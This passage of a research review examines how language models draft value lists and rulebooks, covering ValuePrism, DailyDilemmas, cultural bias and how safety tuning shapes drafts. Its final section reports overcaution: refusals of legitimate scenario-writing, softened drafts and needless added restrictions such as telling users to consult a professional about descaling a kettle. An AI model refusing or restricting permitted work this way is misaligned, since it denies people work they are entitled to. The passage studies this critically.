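ValuePrism has 97,700 values but only 4,200 distinct ones. Even that number overstates the variety, because "autonomy", "personal autonomy" and "individual autonomy" count separately. Duties are more varied, partly because their names include an object, as in "duty to consider animal welfare". Some repetition is reasonable, since honesty is relevant to a great many situations and a person who worked through 31,000 of them would also repeat it. How often is unknown, because Sorensen and colleagues considered it too expensive to have people write lists for the same situations. They report from their own attempts that they could write more accurate lists than GPT-4, but that GPT-4's lists were often broader.

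The researchers also grouped similar entries, and the largest groups concerned promoting and protecting welfare (177 entries), safety (158), respect for autonomy (87), family (83), human well-being (82), property (81), peace (71) and community (69). These numbers are far too small to count every use, so they presumably count different wordings. They show that GPT-4 described family and community, as well as autonomy, in many ways, but they don't show how often it wrote about each.

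It also matters whether GPT-4 lists a value for or against an action. Sorensen and colleagues ran Delphi on the situations and compared its verdicts with the values GPT-4 had listed. When GPT-4 listed respect for authority or unity in support of an action, Delphi rated the action bad at least half the time. GPT-4 tended to list self-reliance and personal responsibility against actions that Delphi rated good, such as giving a man a fish. A drafting model that mostly associates respect for authority with excuses for bad behaviour would probably write different sub-rules from one that associates it with, for example, listening to a doctor. GPT-4 also tended to list personal freedom and personal autonomy in support of actions that Delphi rated bad, so the pattern is not a simple bias against traditional values. Delphi also makes mistakes, and the visitors' choice of situations affects all of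 these results.

For DailyDilemmas, Chiu and colleagues sorted GPT-4's values under five well-known frameworks.

| Framework | What it classifies | Most common in GPT-4's lists | Rare or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | Cultural values, on two scales | The scale from survival to self-expression | The scale from traditional to secular |
| Moral Foundations Theory | Moral concerns | Fairness (35%) | Purity |
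| Maslow's hierarchy | Human needs | Self-esteem (over 40%), then safety and belonging | Bodily needs and self-actualisation |
| Aristotle's virtues | Traits of character | Truthfulness (over 50%), courage (22%), patience (12%) | – |
| Plutchik's wheel | Emotions | Trust | No surprise, aggressiveness or awe |

Chiu and colleagues take the distribution as a sign of GPT-4's own preferences, and suggest that truthfulness may be so common because developers train models to be honest. That could be right, but there are more mundane explanations. Each percentage is a share within one framework, and the one that includes truthfulness has only eight other virtues, among them ambition, patience and liberality (being good with money). Nearly every dilemma about a secret or a white lie will therefore raise truthfulness's share. The missing emotions are even easier to explain, because the prompt asked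 for "fundamental human values" and few people would count surprise as one.

These shares combine the human reference H, the shared skew b and GPT-4's own skew d, and separating them would require human lists and a second drafting model. Chiu and colleagues tried other models, including Llama-2-70B, but these could not follow the complicated instructions. The run-to-run variation e is close to zero because the researchers set the *temperature*, which controls how far a model strays from its most probable continuation, to zero. Higher settings sometimes broke the required format. GPT-4 therefore wrote the most likely value at each point, which makes the dataset a good record of its trained defaults but a poor guide to what it would have added at a higher temperature.

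A model may often list a value yet give it little weight when choosing. Chiu and colleagues gave the dilemmas to six models and recorded how often each value appeared in the chosen and rejected options. Safety was the second most common need in GPT-4's lists, yet all six models tended to choose other needs over it. The models differed on truthfulness. GPT-4-turbo, a later version of GPT-4, favoured it by 9.4%, while Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B went against it by 9.7%.

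OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times, so the shares in the table should not be read as describing any current system. The GPT-4 results are still useful as an example of how such lists are made and how people have tried to check them.

### What people approved

Sorensen and colleagues had workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, check a tenth of ValuePrism, with three workers per item. All three rated the item as good, meaning relevant, sensible and reasonable, in 91% of cases, and accepted its valence in 87%.

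These percentages sound like strong agreement among the workers, but they mostly reflect how often each worker said yes. Individually, the workers approved 97% of the items. Three people who each approved a random 97% would all approve the same item with probability

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.91

which is the reported figure. For valence, the individual rate of 95% gives about 86%, against the observed 87%. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.04 for quality and 0.12 for valence. Sorensen and colleagues reply that kappa is often low when nearly all the answers are the same, and they are right about that. The check does support the claim that most items are reasonable. It gives almost no help in finding the ones that aren't, because the workers hardly ever objected to the same items.

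The standard was also lenient. Under the instructions, workers were to accept an explanation they disagreed with if somebody else could find it reasonable, and not to worry if they came across no bad examples, since this might be luck.

Workers could also tick a box to report a missing value, right or duty, and they did so 0.35% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues conclude that people found it hard to think of anything GPT-4 had missed. But workers who ticked the box also had to write a few words about what was missing, so ticking it took more effort than leaving it blank.

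In a second study, researchers asked people directly about omissions. They recruited 613 Americans through CloudResearch, which can target particular demographic groups, and tried to include groups that AI systems often serve badly. Participants gave 31,000 answers about 683 items in 100 situations. They said whether they personally agreed with each item and whether the list left out any perspective they had on the action. They agreed with the items 81% of the time and reported a missing perspective 30% of the time.

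The paper's main text gives the 0.35% figure as evidence of coverage, while the 30% figure appears only in an appendix. Neither is a good estimate of how often GPT-4 left out something important. Many participants who reported a gap wrote only "Yes", or something that does not fit the scheme of values, rights and duties, such as "do what is correct". Sorensen and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the scheme. Even so, participants reported gaps far more often when the question made it easy to do so.

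Another experiment in the same paper supports this. The researchers trained their own model on ValuePrism and asked people to compare its lists with GPT-4's. When the model produced about 11 items per situation and GPT-4 produced 7, people judged the model's list more complete in 86% of comparisons. This is probably partly because people prefer longer lists. With the relevance filter switched off, the model's lists were about equally long, and people still judged them more complete 81% of the time. But people who saw a longer list beside GPT-4's evidently did not consider GPT-4's exhaustive.

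### Whether groups of people differed

Sorensen and colleagues also looked for differences in the second study by age, gender, race, politics, sexual orientation, religion, religiosity and education. Of their 32 statistical tests, two had p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. Men were more likely than others to report a missing perspective (p = 0.021), and straight participants were less likely (p = 0.029). One or two such results are likely by chance in that many tests, so the researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Neither result remained significant at the corrected threshold of about 0.0016.

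This result cannot establish that the groups were alike, because many of them were small. Hispanic participants reported a missing perspective 36% of the time and white participants 31%. There were only 34 Hispanic participants, and the published standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly 5 points plus or minus 18 for the difference, so the true gap could be more than 20 points. The sample included 228 Christians, three Hindus and two Muslims, so it provides almost no evidence about how Hindus or Muslims see GPT-4's lists, even in the United States. The researchers named the all-American sample as a limitation and hoped to extend the study to other countries.

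Averages can also hide disagreements that run in opposite directions. Liberals agreed with 83% of the items on average and conservatives with 80%, which looks like consensus. Their answers on particular items did not:

| Situation | Item listed by GPT-4 | Liberals who agreed | Conservatives who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a fugitive with food or shelter in Pennsylvania in 1851 | Duty to protect life | 16 of 17 | 7 of 17 |
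| Selling weapons to Saudi Arabia | Right to life | 19 of 19 | 9 of 14 |
| Giving people things for free | Personal responsibility | 4 of 16 | 8 of 9 |

The researchers picked these as the sharpest divisions among 683 items, and with so few people per item, some of the gaps will be due to chance. Such differences still matter for a rulebook. Both sides will give similar average ratings to a list that contains enough items that each side favors. But a developer who turns that list into sub-rules has to decide whether personal responsibility outweighs generosity when someone wants to give things away, and the two sides may well disagree about that.

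### Accepting a value and being represented by the list

All of these agreement figures start from the list and ask how much of it people accept. Whether the list represents a person is a question that starts from the person. Let L be the model's list, P the set of things that the person thinks matter in the situation, and w the weight the person gives to each of them. Then

acceptance = (items in L that the person accepts) ÷ (all items in L)

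representation = (total w of the items in P that are also in L) ÷ (total w of all items in P)

In an invented example, a man who is thinking of proposing distributes ten points among the things that matter to him. He gives six to sharing a religion, two to happiness, one to compatibility and one to his duty to his family. He objects to none of the five items on GPT-4's list for the marriage, so his acceptance is 100%. The list omits religion, so his representation is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. An assistant whose sub-rules came from that list might ask him about happiness and compatibility and never mention religion.

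In a quality check he would count as a satisfied reader. His answer to the agreement question in the second study would not reveal the problem either. Only the question about missing perspectives might reveal it, if he thought of religion while looking at a list that did not mention it. No question in the study was about how much weight anything deserved.

Sorensen and colleagues also tested coverage against an outside list, which could have revealed omissions. They extracted 41 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, searched ValuePrism for the closest entries to each, and judged by hand whether the right was there. They found all but one (97.5%). But a right counted as present whether GPT-4 listed it once or a thousand times, and the researchers accepted some loose matches. They paired the right to "a social and international order" that fulfils the Declaration with "The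 right to freedom", and the family's entitlement to protection by society and the state with "The right to protection". The one right they could not match covers arbitrary interference with privacy, although GPT-4 listed a right to privacy in one of the paper's examples, about declaring income to the tax office.

The Declaration is one tradition's list, mainly of what individuals may claim from others and from the state. It barely covers what a son owes his father or a guest his host. A dataset could include every right in it and still omit most of what matters to someone with a strong sense of such duties. GPT-4's training data also very probably included many copies of the Declaration, so a good score on this test is unsurprising.

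For DailyDilemmas, Chiu and colleagues compared GPT-4's dilemmas with 30 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A program found the three dilemmas closest in meaning to each post, and the researchers judged about half of the 90 pairs to be similar. For five posts with close matches, they then searched the comments for GPT-4's values, or related words, and found 60% of the values.

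That figure also measures acceptance, because it is the share of GPT-4's values that also occurred to the commenters. Nobody used the same comments to count the share of the commenters' values that GPT-4 had listed, which would have been closer to a measure of representation. The researchers chose the five posts because those posts matched well, and they acknowledge that Reddit mostly represents Western viewpoints. There is separate evidence of a Western tilt, which Reddit readers would be unlikely to notice.

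The human check on AIRiskDilemmas also started from the values that Claude had named. For 150 of the dilemmas, Chiu and colleagues had two people rate how strongly each value supported the option it belonged to. The average was 4.25 out of 5. The two raters agreed fairly well (a weighted kappa of 0.61), so this check is better evidence that the labels fit than the Mechanical Turk check. It does not show whether Claude left out a value that the raters would have put first.

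### How one model's omissions reach another

Sorensen and colleagues used ValuePrism to train a smaller model called Kaleido, which can list values for a new situation, explain them and rate their relevance and valence. To teach it relevance, they used the values GPT-4 had listed for a situation as relevant examples and values from its lists for other situations as irrelevant ones. For instance, punctuality was one of the irrelevant values for "Making dinner that I like but nobody else does".

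In examples built this way, a value counts as relevant if GPT-4 listed it. Sorensen and colleagues say that the training objective is closer to predicting whether GPT-4 would generate a value than whether a person would find it relevant. If GPT-4 never mentioned religion in situations about marriage, Kaleido's training data would have no examples in which religion was relevant to a marriage, and might have several in which it was irrelevant. Kaleido can therefore learn to classify a value as irrelevant when it is merely missing from ValuePrism.

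To test how well this represents human opinion, the researchers collected 18 judgments of relevance for each of about 700 items and compared the share of people who found an item relevant with Kaleido's score. The correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.31 across five sizes of the model. They are very unlikely to be due to chance, but Kaleido's scores account for only 6% to 10% of the variation in that share (the correlation squared). Making the model bigger did not help, and the largest version had the lowest correlation.

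These numbers look worse than they should because the items all came from GPT-4's lists and people found most of them relevant, which left little variation to predict. The test also could not detect the problem with omissions, because it included no values that GPT-4 had left out.

Kaleido can also add up its ratings to judge an action. For an action a,

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

where the sum runs over every value, right and duty v that Kaleido lists, R is its relevance, and V(v|a) is its valence, positive if it supports the action and negative if it opposes it. Consider the 19-year-old who wants to leave university to play poker, with invented numbers:

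| Item | Relevance | Valence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | 0.9 | +0.8 | +0.72 |
| Financial security | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.48 |
| Duty to one's parents | 0.7 | −0.6 | −0.42 |

The total is +0.24, in favour of his leaving, with only the first two items, and −0.18, against it, once the third is added. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a system of this kind is easy to inspect and steer, since a user can see what each value contributes and set the weight of any unwanted one to zero. But the user can do this only for values on the list. If the duty to parents is missing, the user sees two sensible entries and a positive total, and has no weight to adjust for that duty.

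The researchers recognised that data from GPT-4 might be limited to the values of majority groups, and they restricted ValuePrism and Kaleido to research use. They built Kaleido partly to make the values behind decisions explicit, and it does make GPT-4's values easier to see than they would be in a chatbot's answer.

### From a principle to a list of values

One part of the DailyDilemmas study comes much closer to drafting. Chiu and colleagues wanted to know whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic act on their developers' published principles. They gave GPT-4-turbo each principle and had it pick, from the 301 values, those that support the principle and those that compete with it. They repeated this ten times and gave each value a weight equal to the share of runs in which GPT-4-turbo had picked it. The paper's main examples include these:

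| Principle (shortened) | Supporting values and weights | Opposing values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Less existentially risky for the human race (Anthropic) | responsibility 1.0, safety 0.8, preservation 0.5, survival 0.2, prudence 0.2 | innovation 1.0, autonomy 0.5, freedom 0.2, and others |
| Flexible and only prefers humans to be in control (Anthropic) | flexibility 1.0, independence 1.0, personal responsibility 0.6 | obedience 1.0, conformity 1.0, authority 0.7, dependence 0.6, dependency 0.4 |
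| Protect people's privacy (OpenAI) | privacy 1.0, confidentiality 1.0 | curiosity 1.0, transparency 1.0, freedom of expression 0.5 |
| Don't try to change anyone's mind (OpenAI) | understanding 1.0, empathy 1.0, respect for autonomy 0.1 | conformity 1.0, authority 0.2 |

GPT-4-turbo connected the principle about human extinction with survival in two runs out of ten. It connected "Don't try to change anyone's mind" with respect for autonomy in one run, though many people would consider that the principle's entire purpose. A developer who ran the prompt once would most likely have received a list that left out autonomy. The run-to-run variation e was almost zero in the dilemmas themselves, but here it is large enough to change which values the model connects with a principle.

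Anthropic's principle about human control favours a response that is flexible and content for humans to be in charge, which seems to call for some obedience from the AI. GPT-4-turbo put obedience on the opposing side and independence on the supporting side in every run, so repetition would not have fixed the problem. Perhaps it treated the principle as being about people's independence.

GPT-4-turbo's reading of the principle heavily influenced the verdict on whether Claude 3 Haiku follows it. Chiu and colleagues scored Claude 3 Haiku by how often its choices in matching dilemmas carried the supporting or the opposing values, each multiplied by its weight. The supporting side came to 12.6 and the opposing side to 15.3, a difference of −2.7, and they cited this as a case where the model leaned against its own principle. If obedience and authority, which contributed 5.7 points to the opposing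 side, had been on the supporting side, the same choices would have scored 18.3 against 9.6, a difference of +8.7. This second figure is only an illustration, because a different reading would also have led to different dilemmas.

AIRiskDilemmas has a related problem, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet did nearly all the drafting. It wrote the dilemmas, named the values behind each option, sorted those values into classes and decided which options amounted to risky behaviour. Chiu and colleagues then ranked each tested model's values by how often it chose the options that carried them. All the leading models, from several companies, ranked privacy first or second. The researchers suggest that developers have converged on protecting personal data, perhaps because the law requires it. But Claude may instead have tended to attach privacy to the option that any sensible reader would choose, in which case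 every model would rank privacy highly whatever its developer wanted. Comparing the tested models cannot show which explanation is right, since they all answered the same dilemmas, but testing them on a second set drafted by a different model might.

The differences between the tested models are more reliable for the same reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked care among their top three values, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked it tenth and eleventh. In one dilemma, an AI that teaches creative writing finds what looks like a hidden cry for help in a student's essay, although it was told to grade technique. The first two models reported it and the other two did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the same dilemma for all four, so its drafting cannot by itself explain why they chose differently.

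The researchers also asked two models directly which of two values mattered more, for every pair of the 16. The resulting rankings had little relation to those implied by the models' choices. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly, but their choices ranked it first. Part of the discrepancy may come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels for the value each option stood for, because the ranking implied by the choices depends on them. Still, a developer who asked either model to rank values for a rulebook would have found privacy near the bottom, even though the same model often protected it in particular cases.

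## Western cultural assumptions in generated values and norms

The people who checked GPT-4's lists for ValuePrism all lived in the United States, so they were badly placed to notice assumptions that most Americans share. One such assumption may be that adults decide for themselves whom to marry, where to live and how much they owe their parents. Researchers often report that language models lean towards such views, and call this lean Western because Western countries supplied most of the training text. In the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) reports that 93% of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was in English.

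A Western tilt in a rulebook would be a shared skew b that grows when the human reference H comes from a society that appears little in the training text. Much of the evidence comes from having models answer questionnaires about values or judge behaviour, which a drafter does not do. Studies of the texts that models write are closer to drafting.

### "Support family life" under two defaults

One hand-written expansion of the principle "support family life" starts from the consent of each person involved, and another starts from duties to elders.

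| Request | Individual consent as the default | Duties to elders as the default |
|---|---|---|
| A letter telling a widowed father that he cannot move in | Write the letter. | Ask who will care for him before writing it. |
| An application for a job abroad that the user's parents oppose | Help with the application. | Ask how the parents will manage before helping. |
| Keeping a grandmother's cancer diagnosis from her | Decline to help hide it. | Help the family choose what to tell her. |
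| Managing an ageing father's bank account | Help only once the father has agreed. | Help, since this is a son's or daughter's job. |
| A monthly budget | Write a standard budget. | Include a line for supporting parents. |
| A brother who hits their mother | Put the mother's safety first. | Put the mother's safety first. |

Five of the six sub-rules differ between drafts, although each draft has two restrictive ones. The change to the budget rule is the easiest to miss, because someone checking a rulebook for cultural bias would probably look at the rule on diagnoses and skip the one on budgets. But a user who sends a third of her pay home would get a budget that doesn't account for that money.

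Labeling the columns American and Asian would be a mistake, because the values people in Asian cultures put first can depend on the topic. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to build a dataset called Re3Culture. Participants wrote over 20,000 principles by completing templates about what people in their culture encourage or avoid. In the instructions, the sample answer for Singapore encourages people to "care for their parents' well-being as part of their family responsibilities". Participants also ranked the values behind their answers to concrete questions. On law, rights and social justice, conformity carried more weight than self-direction (0.201 against 0.153, averaged over the four cultures). On personal life choices the order reversed, with 0.361 for self-direction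 and 0.115 for conformity, so the man with the job offer might find plenty of support in Seoul.

Members of the same culture also disagree with one another. On the measure Yao and colleagues used, demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306, compared with 0.354 between cultures. The label "Western" also covers countries whose values differ. Johnson cites the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, in which 69.5% of Americans but only 51.2% of Australians preferred freedom to security.

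### Answers to value surveys

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz devised a questionnaire of 40 short portraits, such as a man who thinks it important to be in charge. Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 to 6. Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave it to ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese-built model. All three gave their highest ratings to the portraits about helping others and caring for the world. For ChatGPT and Gemini, the odds of a higher rating on these portraits were about 3.5 times those on portraits about independence and excitement. Segerer collected no human ratings, so people in most countries may have the same preference.

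Segerer expected DeepSeek to rate care for others higher than the American models did, and power and achievement lower, in line with a more collectivist culture. Only the second prediction held, and the estimate is very imprecise (−2.08 on the model's scale, with a 95% interval from −5.28 to −0.10). DeepSeek's explanations suggest a more mundane cause than culture. Its response to an item about a man who wants to impress others was, "As an AI, I don't have personal goals". Gemini's response was "a little like me", with the explanation that its developers judge it by its performance. The two models may differ only in how far they answer a questionnaire written for people as if it applied to them. If so, DeepSeek could still write sub-rules that encourage ambition in a user as warmly as Gemini's do.

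Building a model for another language does not reliably change its values. *PLURAL* (2026), by Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, cites earlier work by members of the same team, which found that models made for regional languages write them fluently but still reflect American values. Those were not Chinese models, so the finding only suggests that a developer who wants what the second column of the family table describes may not get it just by switching to DeepSeek.

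*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological tests given to models, reports that survey answers are also sensitive to the prompt and that researchers still dispute whether the tests capture a lasting pattern or mere imitation. Johnson found that LaMDA, a 2022 Google model, gave divergent answers about family depending on whether the question used "important", "not important" or "unimportant". Some answers do not look Western. Johnson's tests placed PaLM, another early Google model, closest to Russia and Vietnam and furthest from the Netherlands on whether people would object to homosexual neighbours.

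However, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reviews many audits and concludes that the Western skew persists across paraphrases, translations and assigned personas, even though individual answers vary. The direction of the skew is therefore better supported than any single score.

Even if a model answered a values questionnaire consistently, its answers would be a poor guide to the rules it writes. Yao and colleagues tested whether a person's answers to a shorter Schwartz questionnaire predicted which of two values that person would rank higher in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Chiu and colleagues found a similar gap in how models ranked privacy.

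### Judgments of everyday behaviour

Judging cases is closer to writing rules, because a sub-rule also attaches a verdict to a kind of case. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, compared models with surveys on moral questions such as divorce and euthanasia. In the World Values Survey data, the average variance between countries was 0.075. The models produced variances between 0.004 and 0.021, greatly understating how much countries disagree. But the largest of these models had only 774 million parameters, very few by current standards, and some dated from 2019, so the result may not apply to later models.

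The compression persisted in much stronger models. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used ratings from more than 25,000 people, mostly students, in 90 societies. They had rated 150 scenarios that combined 15 behaviours, such as laughing or flirting, with 10 situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

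For each scenario, the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies was on average 0.43 to 0.49 times that of the survey averages, so the models made societies look less than half as different as they are. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. The correlation between estimates and survey averages across societies was 0.23 to 0.33 for a typical scenario.

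The two errors compound. If one fits a straight line that predicts the model's estimate from the survey average, its slope is

slope = r × (spread of estimates ÷ spread of survey averages)

For GPT-5 this is roughly 0.27 × 0.49 ≈ 0.13, so if people in one society rate a behaviour 2 points more acceptable than people in another, GPT-5's estimates would differ by about a quarter of a point on average. This is only a rough guide, because the figures are averages over scenarios. The models did better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgarity. They did badly on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. This is discouraging for drafting, because a rulebook mostly deals with ordinary requests like the one about the budget.

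Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society, and a drafting model usually isn't given one either. For three of the four models, these ratings were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Britain were also among the closest.

Despite this apparently strong evidence of an American default, the models' unprompted answers did not match Americans' surveyed norms especially well. When the researchers ranked the 90 societies by how close their real ratings were to the unprompted answers, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. So the models default to something like their own version of American norms, which an American panel might also find slightly off. However, the same researchers cite a study in which models estimated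 everyday American norms more accurately than most human participants did.

### How GPT-3 rewrote the values in its sources

Summarising is even closer to drafting, because the model has to choose what to write. In 2021, Johnson and six colleagues had GPT-3 summarise short texts from several countries, using OpenAI's preset prompts for a brief summary and for one a second grader could follow. They picked texts with clear values that they expected to clash with mainstream American ones. They ran each text several times and decided together whether the summaries had kept its values.

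| Source text | Summaries | Kept the values | One of the altered summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms law, which puts public safety before gun ownership | 6 | 4 | Warns of the end of the right to self-defence and tells readers to lobby against the bill |
| Simone de Beauvoir, mocking men who want a woman to resist before she submits | 9 | 3 | Women find nice men boring and are attracted to dangerous ones |
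| Angela Merkel in 2015, on the duty to help refugees | 20 | 5 | Favours limiting immigration |
| A French government text on *laïcité*, the secularism of the state | 12 | 1 | The government is worried about the rise of Islam and the decline of French culture |

Only one of GPT-3's six summaries of the firearms law reversed the law's values. Another blamed the Greens, an Australian party. Of the 15 failures on Merkel's speech, 10 changed its values and 5 were irrelevant or made little sense, so GPT-3's weak German probably caused some of them. GPT-3 preserved the values of a United Nations convention on women's rights.

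Johnson calls this GPT-3's "American accent". The firearms summary fits that description well, because it reads like a campaign leaflet from an American gun-rights group and nothing in the Australian text suggests one. The evidence is weaker in the other cases. French politicians have also complained about Islam and national decline, so the views in that summary need not be American. Cultural distance cannot explain why GPT-3 failed on an American text, a 1964 speech by Malcolm X, for which it produced output so toxic that the team did not publish it.

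The team chose texts likely to cause trouble and had no matching set of texts with mainstream American values, so the counts do not show how much worse GPT-3 did on texts with foreign values. GPT-3 had also received little of the training that teaches later models to follow instructions. OpenAI kept changing the model during the tests and has since withdrawn it, so nobody can repeat them. Researchers trying the idea on a current model would want the missing comparison set, and judges who did not know which result the team expected.

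Johnson does not claim to have measured how often such outputs occur, but argues that even a rare one matters in a system that many people use. This argument applies fairly strongly to drafting, where a developer may run the prompt only once. GPT-3 reversed the meaning of the firearms law even though its prompt included the source text, and a principle like "support family life" contains much less that could contradict a wrong guess.

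### Scenarios and norms from newer models

Newer models can write from values unlike their defaults when someone spells those values out. Agarwal and colleagues built the PLURAL dataset from an international survey of 156,658 people in 92 countries. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and gave a language model each person's demographic profile and survey answers, for example on whether children should learn independence or obedience. The model then wrote a realistic request to an AI assistant, a response the person would prefer and one they would not. GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, picked at random, wrote about 500,000 such examples.

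They then checked whether the countries were still recognisable. A simple classifier given the original survey answers of people from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe identified the right country 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Given only the difference between the preferred and rejected responses, it was right 78.0% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from local details rather than values, because the models had seen the demographic profiles. Still, most of the national differences remained even though a model wrote every sentence. The survey answers had already specified whether obedience mattered more than independence, whereas a model drafting rules from a short principle has to make that choice itself.

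In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a harder task, in which models had to work out the relevant norms themselves. Given a question and its cultural setting, one model wrote the norms and a second, small model used them to answer. The second model was always the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. In the paper's example, a request for sunscreen advice also calls for advice on suitable clothing. The table shows results on 483 questions with reference norms.

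| Writer of the norms | Answers with at least one reference norm | Average share of an answer's norm claims that matched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.7% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 74.9% | 45.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.4% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.3% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained to write norms | 76.8% | 53.2% |

Written norms clearly helped, but even with the best writers, about half of the answers' claims about norms matched nothing in the reference. Those claims are not necessarily wrong, because the reference list may be incomplete. The small model may also have added some of them itself. A model scored the answers, but two people who checked 200 of them gave broadly similar figures.

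Norms from the untrained Qwen3.5-9B made the answers worse on a second set of questions, drawn from online descriptions of cultural practices. The share of answers with at least one matching claim fell from 81.3% to 67.7%. Part of the fall may be due to failed attempts to write norms, which the researchers counted as zero.

These results do not measure a Western tilt, because Zhang and colleagues did not record what kind of norm replaced a missing one. Qwen3.5-9B's lower score also does not show how Chinese-built models differ, since the model's small size alone could explain why Claude Opus 5.5 did better.

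Rahman and colleagues tested a situation closer to one in which a developer might discuss a draft with a model. They had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked the dilemma through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed not to recommend a decision or argue for any value. The others read a fixed text of AI-written considerations. Those who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal values relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale. The change came mainly from the values of power and achievement and had almost vanished by the next task.

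A temporary shift could still matter if the person approves a sub-rule before it fades. The result is also surprising given Segerer's questionnaire, where the models rated care for others highest. Perhaps the models express concern for others in questionnaires but focus in conversation on what the individual stands to gain, though Rahman and colleagues did not test that explanation.

### Asking for another culture's view

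Prompting a model for another culture's perspective may not correct these assumptions. Eriksson and colleagues named the society in every prompt of their main test, and the models still made societies too similar. Using the local language helped a little. In a test on 16 societies, it restored between 22% and 69% of the missing variation, depending on the model, but in two of the four models the added variation did not match the real differences any better. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between them in either English or Arabic.

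Agarwal and colleagues tried a lighter prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They told it which country the user came from, then compared its answers to everyday dilemmas with that country's scores in GLOBE, a study of cultural values among middle managers. The error fell by only 1.4–6.3%, which was not statistically significant. Giving the model the country's GLOBE scores was often no better than giving it nothing. A stronger model, or an explicit request to write from that country's point of view, might do better.

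Training on the PLURAL examples worked better than either prompt and cut the error by 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. In a blind comparison, people in those two countries judged the trained model's answers more typical of their country's values about 70% of the time. But the trained models for different countries showed only about 18% of the variation found between the real country profiles.

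Yao and colleagues found that role-play prompts brought models closer to the communities in Re3Culture, but a random subset of real participants still represented each community better. The models also made members of the same community too alike, and generally matched people aged 18 to 44 better than older people. A rulebook about duties to elders drafted by such a model would therefore represent the elders' own views worst.

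Participants in Re3Culture answered each question twice, once for what their community expects and once for what they personally think. The role-playing models mostly came closer to the answers about community expectations. A model asked for a Singaporean version of "support family life" would therefore probably write the duties that Singaporeans believe their community expects, and might overstate how much they personally want those duties. Before calling the draft biased, the developer would have to decide whether to use community expectations or personal views as H.

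Some defaults may persist even after further training. Agarwal and colleagues' models improved on most of the nine GLOBE dimensions but hardly moved on gender equality. Matching some countries more closely would have meant, for example, favouring men over women for jobs. The researchers suggest that the model's existing safety norms may have prevented this, and leave open whether overriding those norms would be faithful representation or harmful bias.

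## How refusals and safety tuning change what gets drafted

Safety tuning may explain why further training barely changed some defaults, such as the models' answers on gender equality. It can also affect the rules a model drafts on any subject its developer considers dangerous. If someone asks a drafting model for twenty scenarios about household chemicals, with a sub-rule for each, safety tuning could change the result in three ways.

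| Effect | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model writes 19 scenarios and declines to write one about a man who wants to poison his neighbour's dog. | Keep a list of every request and count the missing drafts by topic. |
| Softening | In the draft, the man asks whether slug pellets could harm his own dog. | Show a second reader the request and the draft, and ask whether the danger is still there. |
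| Added restriction | A sub-rule about descaling a kettle tells the user to consult a professional. | Check each restriction against the principle, and compare the total with what human drafters add. |

Refusals are harder to notice in a large dataset than in a single conversation because researchers delete them. For *SynthDetoxM* (2025), a dataset of toxic sentences rewritten politely, researchers trained a separate program to recognise refusals so they could remove them. Anyone who receives only the cleaned file cannot tell what is missing. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) describes a similar project whose researchers chose GPT-4o mini because it had refused less often than GPT-4o in early trials. When it did refuse, they tried again with more detailed instructions, but it still refused to rewrite some texts.

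### The scenarios that three models did not write

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had models write test questions based on 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and, for each pair, asked a model to write a user question that would force an assistant to trade one value off against the other. The model then rewrote the question twice, once with the user leaning heavily towards each value. Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 each wrote about a third of the questions.

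Three versions of 150,000 questions would make 450,000. After the researchers removed refusals and incomplete outputs, over 410,000 remained, so the loss was at most

(450,000 − 410,000) ÷ 450,000 ≈ 9%

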